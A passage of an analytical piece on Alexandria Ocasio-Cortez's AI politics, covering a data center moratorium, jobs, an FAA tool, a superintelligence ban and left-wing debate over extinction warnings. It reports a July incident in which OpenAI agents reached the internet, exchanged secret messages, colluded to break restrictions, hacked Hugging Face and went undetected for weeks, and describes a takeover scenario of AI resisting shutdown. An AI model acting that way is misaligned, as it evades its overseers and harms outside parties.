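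Other items on her list were there before xAI. The coal ash comes from a power plant that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, closed in 2018. A 2013 study had already put the cancer risk from air pollution in southwest Memphis at four times the national average. The "gray water treatment plant" she saw is meant to cool computers with recycled wastewater instead of the city's drinking water. xAI added pollution to a neighborhood that already had too much, which is a serious charge. But the claim that "everyone" is being poisoned goes beyond the evidence, and nobody could yet show that a data center opened in 2024 had caused cancer.

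She also reminded the committee that members had seen a sample of well water and warned that contaminated supplies can take decades to clean up. The best-known complaint comes from a couple in Mansfield, Georgia, who say sediment filled their well after Meta began building nearby. Meta commissioned a study that found a connection unlikely. Few owners of private wells have test results from before construction, so such disputes are hard to settle. Pallone (2026), the committee's top Democrat, cited reports that officials had approved some data centers without analyzing their water use.

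Her claim that data centers raise electric bills "across the country" is too broad. The clearest case of data centers raising costs is PJM, the grid that serves 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available, and its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of one year's auction costs to data centers. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, states with growing demand tended to have smaller price increases.

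The two findings are compatible. A hypothetical local grid costs $100 million a year to maintain and delivers a billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay a grid charge of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours. If the existing lines can carry the load, the charge falls to 8 cents. If the data center needs new lines costing $50 million a year and all customers share the expense, the charge rises to 12 cents. The effect on household bills depends largely on spare capacity and on who pays for the expansion. The problem may grow, since Pallone's office projects in *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) that data centers could use more than 15% of US electricity by 2030.

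### Jobs and automation

Ocasio-Cortez has not always treated automation as a threat. In March 2019, she told an audience at the South by Southwest festival that "we should not be haunted by the specter of being automated out of work." She said people are afraid because they live in a society where "if you don't have a job, you are left to die." She argued that automation could give people more time for education, art and science if they shared the gains.

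The moratorium bill's requirement to share AI companies' wealth follows from that view, but its requirement to prevent job displacement does not. In 2019 she complained that losing a job means losing security, a problem a government can address by guaranteeing income and health care without preserving the job. The two requirements can also conflict, because stopping companies from automating work reduces the gains to share.

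On July 21, Ocasio-Cortez told the committee that talk of higher productivity means "millions of people stand to lose their jobs", and asked, "What is the plan?" Higher productivity does not always mean fewer jobs. Suppose 100 clerks process 1,000 insurance claims a day, and AI raises each clerk's output from 10 claims to 12.5. The company then needs only 80 clerks for the same work. If lower costs bring in 25% more claims, it needs all 100. The effect on jobs depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Even if total employment stays the same, some people can lose their jobs.

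By early 2026, the evidence showed harm to some young workers but not to overall employment. Economists at Stanford found in 2025 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work. In March 2026 economists at Anthropic, which sells AI and so has an interest in the answer, reported no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, though they saw signs that companies were hiring fewer young people into those occupations. US employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, though some may have done so to avoid admitting weak sales.

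"Millions" was therefore a forecast. The bill's findings also rely on forecasts, mostly from executives. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. These executives know the technology well, but they also gain when investors believe it can replace workers. None of these employment figures reflect the much more capable models released since, so they offer limited reassurance. Ocasio-Cortez's demand for a plan does not depend on the layoffs having already happened.

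Her next intervention on AI at work was about safety. On September 21, 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using an AI tool called SMART at the three main airports around Washington. Ocasio-Cortez complained that the agency had not published a safety evaluation or "sufficiently" consulted controllers. In a letter that her office announced in *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause* (2026), she and other members asked for a pause and questioned whether the FAA had trained staff to use the tool. She did not claim that controllers would lose their jobs because of it.

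The tool analyzes weather, airline schedules and airport capacity to predict congestion and recommend schedule changes. It does not direct planes in the air, according to *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it "dumb AI" and said controllers would always control the airspace. That lowers the stakes, but a bad forecast can still send too many flights toward one airport, so the request for test results was reasonable. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) that a conversation with the FAA's head had eased some of his worries, but he still helped lead the letter eleven days later.

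### Objections to a moratorium

Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, criticized the moratorium, saying he would not help China take the lead in AI, Fine Day Radio reported. He shared the view of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who had likened a halt to surrender. How strong this objection is depends on how long the halt lasts. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15%. If American capacity stood still while China's doubled every year, China would pull ahead during the third year. A six-month halt would reduce the American lead only slightly, but a halt that depended on Congress agreeing about jobs, safety and climate could easily last three years.

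Companies might also build abroad. AI Now describes the same problem within the United States, where a project that met resistance in Memphis moved across the state line and still affected the same people's air and water. A national moratorium would stop companies from avoiding resistance by moving to another state, and Sanders's office says the export ban would prevent a global race. The ban could slow foreign construction, since most data centers rely on American-designed chips, but China makes its own chips and smugglers already evade narrower controls. American chip companies would also lose most of their customers for new AI hardware, at home and abroad.

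Construction workers would lose jobs as soon as work stopped. Their unions have generally supported data center projects, which can employ more than a thousand people at the peak of construction but far fewer once they open. The bill offers these workers union jobs at prevailing wages on any data centers built after the halt. That would improve the later jobs, but the bill provides no money for workers idled in the meantime.

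The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, argues that rules aimed at specific harms would work better than a halt on construction, according to Intelligibberish's *Sanders and AOC Want to Freeze AI Data Center Construction*. This is plainly right for several of the harms Ocasio-Cortez cites. Existing data centers would keep serving ICE and generating deepfakes, and some image generators run on a home computer. The argument is weaker for higher power bills and local pollution, because the data centers themselves cause those harms.

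Supporters can answer that the halt is meant to pressure Congress. Engadget's *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduce a bill to pause US data center construction* quotes Sanders as saying, "A moratorium will give us time." Data centers are expensive and hard to hide, which makes a halt easier to enforce than most rules on software. Companies that could not build would have a strong reason to want a new law, but they might find it cheaper to lobby for repeal than to accept all three conditions.

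Congress has narrower options. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) describes the GRID Savings Act, which would make data centers that need at least 150 megawatts pay the grid costs they cause. A separate bipartisan bill, the GRID Act, would keep new facilities of 20 megawatts or more off the grid altogether. This would protect households from higher bills, but could encourage companies to install their own gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis.

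### Public opinion and the bill's prospects

In a Heatmap poll published in September 2025, 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby. The November 2026 elections included 41 ballot measures on data centers in ten states, and Edwards reports that in all but one, voters supported some form of restriction or ban. Most of the measures concerned particular places or rules, so the results do not show that a majority wants a national halt. Newsweek also found that the strongest supporters of faster data center construction were the most likely to lose their seats, but the election was a Democratic landslide, and some of them would have lost anyway.

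Opposition crosses party lines. Cohen's *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (2026), in The Nation, argues that it could unite rural and urban communities behind Democrats. Rep. Sewell's office, in *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (2026), stresses the demand for water in her Alabama district. But some advocates overstate how far the movement has spread. Sanders's office said in March that more than 100 communities had enacted moratoriums, while the watchdog Good Jobs First, cited by Truthout that month, had counted about 54.

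The moratorium has had little support in Congress. By late August the House bill had 14 cosponsors and the Senate bill had none. The proposal gained attention after the elections, when members and members-elect held a press conference on November 17 to demand its passage (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). But a day later Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, was still firmly opposed, according to Patteson and Merino's *Daily on Energy* (2026). The bill therefore has almost no chance of a House vote before it lapses in January.

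Its prospects in the House will then improve. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, an original cosponsor, is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of floor debate. *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) identified Pallone as the potential next chair of Energy and Commerce. He has backed a national moratorium since June, but he wants it to last until data centers no longer harm "our nation's air, water, and power bills", without the Ocasio-Cortez bill's conditions on AI products or workers' share of the gains. The version most likely to reach the floor may therefore omit much of her bill's regulation of AI itself.

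Any version would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. His administration wants faster permits for AI construction, and he has treated the backlash as a public relations problem, saying that data center companies "need some PR help" because people think electricity prices will go up (Fortune, 2026).

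## Extinction warnings and the superintelligence ban: where she and AI safety advocates differ

Sanders soon proposed going much further than the moratorium. On September 3, 2026, he and Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across nearly all mental tasks. Sanders's office cited a July incident in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. More than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, were involved. The agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

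Five days after the announcement, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months there, giving up his equity. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that it could happen "in the next few years". Scientists at OpenAI also backed the warning, while a senior Pentagon official rejected it, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

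Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu of California promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a select committee. One senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." Republican leaders showed no urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November election.

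Sanders and Casar released their bill on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence more broadly than most people would. The definition includes any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Some models already on sale arguably qualify, so the permanent ban might cover existing products.

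### What Ocasio-Cortez has said

The clearest account of her response comes from the left-wing Norwegian newspaper Klassekampen, which reported on September 21 that she considers the fear of evil AI robots a distraction from the technology industry's dangerous financial speculation and corruption. Grasaas-Stavenes (2026), in *Langer ut mot KI-gambling* ("Lashing out at AI gambling"), added that Ocasio-Cortez expects technology oligarchs to let ordinary people pay if the AI bubble bursts. She had made the same argument at the chatbot hearing, and here she applied it to the extinction warnings.

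These are the newspaper's words in Norwegian, not hers, and they do not make clear whether she thinks the danger is imaginary or thinks it could be real but that executives are using it to hide their finances. Someone who held the second view could still vote for the ban.

Ocasio-Cortez has avoided saying whether she would support halting AI development. In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call for AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Her chief of staff, Mike Casca, pointed out that she was leading the moratorium bill in the House but declined to comment on halting the technology, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*. None of the others embraced the idea, and about half did not reply.

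Her silence is weak evidence that she opposes a halt. In December 2025, her spokesperson also declined to say whether she supported a moratorium on data centers, pointing instead to her remarks about chatbots "causing children to take their own lives" and data centers polluting communities (Axios, *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028*, 2025). Three months later, she and Sanders announced the moratorium bill.

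In the June 2026 release for that bill, she spoke of "the existential harm AI poses to our society". Her examples were ICE surveillance, sexual deepfakes and the effects of data centers. Together these could do lasting damage to a free society, which is the more natural reading of her phrase, though none is an existential risk in the safety advocates' sense. But the bill she introduced that day also quotes Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction, so she was at least willing to use the extinction argument to support a bill she wanted for other reasons.

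### Comparison with AI safety advocates

| | Ocasio-Cortez | AI safety advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Harms given priority | Deepfakes, surveillance, pollution, lost jobs, a financial crash | Human extinction or permanent loss of control |
| Main cause | Companies seeking profit without federal rules | Companies racing to build systems they cannot reliably control |
| Preferred remedies | Lawsuits by victims, a halt to construction, no bailouts | Safety tests, limits on development, in some cases a pause or ban |
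| Experts relied on | Psychiatrists, privacy researchers, auditors of bias | AI researchers, including company insiders |

Ocasio-Cortez and AI safety advocates agree most on causes, and neither side trusts the companies to regulate themselves. Sanders's office noted that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and accused them of doing nothing meaningful to keep those promises. The two sides' remedies also overlap. Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium could end only after Congress required federal approval of AI products before release, and the superintelligence ban would require the same for advanced systems.

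A halt to construction would also slow the growth of the computing power used to train more capable models, which makes the moratorium attractive to some safety advocates. But companies could keep training models in existing data centers, and the moratorium would not have prevented the July incident at OpenAI. The superintelligence ban would not address turbines in Memphis or a deepfake on a classmate's phone, so a legislator worried about all of these harms would need both kinds of law.

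Casar has acted on both worries, introducing the resolution against bailing out AI companies a month after he released the superintelligence ban. The two positions are consistent, because a company can be overpriced and still build something dangerous. Financial trouble could increase the danger if it led the company to spend less on safety.

Safety advocates see an opportunity in the wider anger at AI companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute as saying that no other issue had Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Sanders "fighting for the same thing". Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, appeared with Sanders at an event in Washington that September, but Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, found that their proposals differed widely.

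The alliance between safety advocates and the left can be uncomfortable. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, attended a British protest that February that the safety group Pause AI organized with a left-leaning group. He complained of "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" that he did not want to support. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, which quotes him, also reports that AI risk groups and Sanders's camp have backed rival candidates in some Democratic primaries.

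### The distraction argument and the split on the left

The view that Klassekampen attributed to Ocasio-Cortez is a version of the distraction argument, which holds that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms and serves the companies' interests. Its best-known proponents are researchers rather than politicians. In 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI, Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues objected that the letter focused on imagined future dangers. They wanted regulators to address what companies were already doing to workers and the public.

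Since then, much of the criticism has been aimed at Sanders. Bender and Hanna (2026) criticized a panel he had hosted on existential risk in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast. In his July essay, Marx accused Sanders of repeating the industry's exaggerations but wrote that Ocasio-Cortez "does not seem to have fallen for" them. Marx inferred her view from her work on chatbots, deepfakes and the bubble, and quoted nothing from her about extinction.

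The dispute has reached her political base. Ocasio-Cortez belongs to the New York City chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America but not to the national organization, according to Axios' *Inside the socialists' civil war over AOC and 2028* (2026). When the City Council called a hearing on AI after the September warnings, the chapter's Tech Action Working Group urged members to testify about surveillance, electricity bills and other present harms. "We are living them right now," it wrote in *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026). The group also said the industry's leaders had warned of extinction "in the distant future", although Coxon had spoken of the end of the decade. *How AI divided New York's democratic socialists* (Capelouto, 2026) found that the chapter's members were united against the industry but disagreed about why.

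Wimbish and Dayen (2026), two journalists at the progressive magazine The American Prospect, objected to the rush for new legislation. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, they asked why anyone should panic when the government could use existing laws. Those laws work well for fraud, unfair business practices and hacking, where officials can prosecute a company for what it has done, but less well for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because prosecution would come too late.

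Other socialists think their own side has become complacent. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, Phillips (2026) grants that Silicon Valley has oversold its products before and that many predicted apocalypses never came. But he points out that in the story of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf eventually arrives. He argues that suspicion of the people sounding the alarm "should not substitute for examining evidence".

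The distraction argument combines claims about the companies' motives, the public's attention and the technology's capabilities, and each claim could be right or wrong independently of the others.

### Motive

AI executives do benefit from making their products sound powerful. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. The warnings did not ruin Anthropic, which sold shares to the public on November 19, ten weeks after Coxon resigned, in the largest stock market debut ever, as Alberto Toscano noted in In These Times' *The Superintelligence Racket*. Investors may have bought the shares despite the warnings rather than because of them.

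Wimbish and Dayen suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending money so fast that finances, rather than safety, could explain their talk of slowing down. On the right, David Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. If critics treat both racing ahead and slowing down as signs of greed, no decision by the companies could count as evidence against the theory that greed motivates them.

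Barrett (2026) argues more carefully in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* that chief executives describe an existential threat as if they were passive witnesses to it and somebody else should prevent it. This is a fair criticism of Altman and Amodei, who could slow their own companies' work without waiting for Congress, though each would risk falling behind competitors.

The employees' warnings are much harder to explain as marketing. Coxon gave up his job and his stake in a company that was about to go public, though after four months he may not have had much stock to lose. Hubinger and Marks stayed at Anthropic, so they made no such sacrifice. But employees of several AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti,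 2026). The bill would ban superintelligence and imprison people who build it, which anyone trying to market the technology would be unlikely to support.

Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment rather than a measurement, and it could be wrong even if he is sincere. Company researchers do have one advantage over outside critics, because they work with new models weeks before the public sees them (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). But this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking what they say, so Phillips points to people outside the industry, including Andrew Bailey and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Their warnings about banks and cyberattacks support the view that AI poses dangers well beyond those Ocasio-Cortez emphasizes, but they are not predictions of extinction.

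### Attention

UW Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes a BBC article in which Bender said AI companies tell people to "look over here" and ignore environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. In a 2025 article in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, they reported three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or praised its benefits, and were then asked about their concerns. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned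 about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. But the experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, not how editors choose front-page stories or how legislators spend their time, which is more limited than concern.

The record on this point is mixed. Coxon's warning did change the subject in Washington, where the backlash had until then centered on jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers. The New York hearing also supports the critics. The council speaker, Julie Menin, invited the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google, and the socialists' technology group said this gave them the spotlight on how to regulate their own products. But in Congress, Speaker Johnson went ahead with plans for a vote on a data center bill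 the week after Coxon resigned. The DEFIANCE Act had stalled in the House without a vote months before the September warnings, so they cannot be why it stalled.

### Capability

Marx considers warnings of extinction absurd, whatever the motives behind them, because he thinks AI systems are feeble. He borrows the writer Ted Chiang's description of chatbots as "autocomplete on steroids" and says there is no understanding or thought behind them. The LPE Project, a left-leaning network of law and political economy scholars, published a similar argument that an AI crisis will come from people overestimating the technology.

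"Autocomplete" describes part of how companies train these models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text, but it is a poor guide to what the finished systems can do. An agent built on such a model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next command. The agent can write software or break into a network by repeating this loop. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the effect on the company was the same whether or not the agents understood what they were doing.

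Measurements of longer tasks are also evidence against Marx's view. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. It calls this the model's "time horizon". In March 2025 it reported that the best model's horizon was about one hour on its tasks, mostly in software, and had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate the horizon more than triples in a year, and Marx was writing sixteen months later. These systems are far more capable than the word "autocomplete" suggests, although a model that fails half the time still needs supervision and tasks with checkable answers are tidier than most jobs.

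METR's results do not show that AI could kill everyone. Nathan Robinson, a left-wing magazine editor whom Phillips quotes, asked a reasonable question, "What's the mechanism?" Sanders's office suggests one answer, that AI could help someone make a biological weapon that kills tens of millions of people. That would be an immense catastrophe but far short of extinction. Advocates who warn of extinction usually describe a system that pursues its own goals, resists attempts to shut it down and gains enough power to succeed. In the July incident, agents evaded human restrictions, which is one part of that scenario, but OpenAI eventually discovered them.

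Nobody has shown that Ocasio-Cortez shares Marx's low opinion of the technology, and some of her statements are hard to reconcile with it. Marx dismisses the claim that AI will eliminate vast numbers of jobs as industry exaggeration. Six days after his essay appeared, she told the Energy and Commerce Committee that millions of people stood to lose their jobs. AI would have to be much more powerful than autocomplete to eliminate that many jobs.
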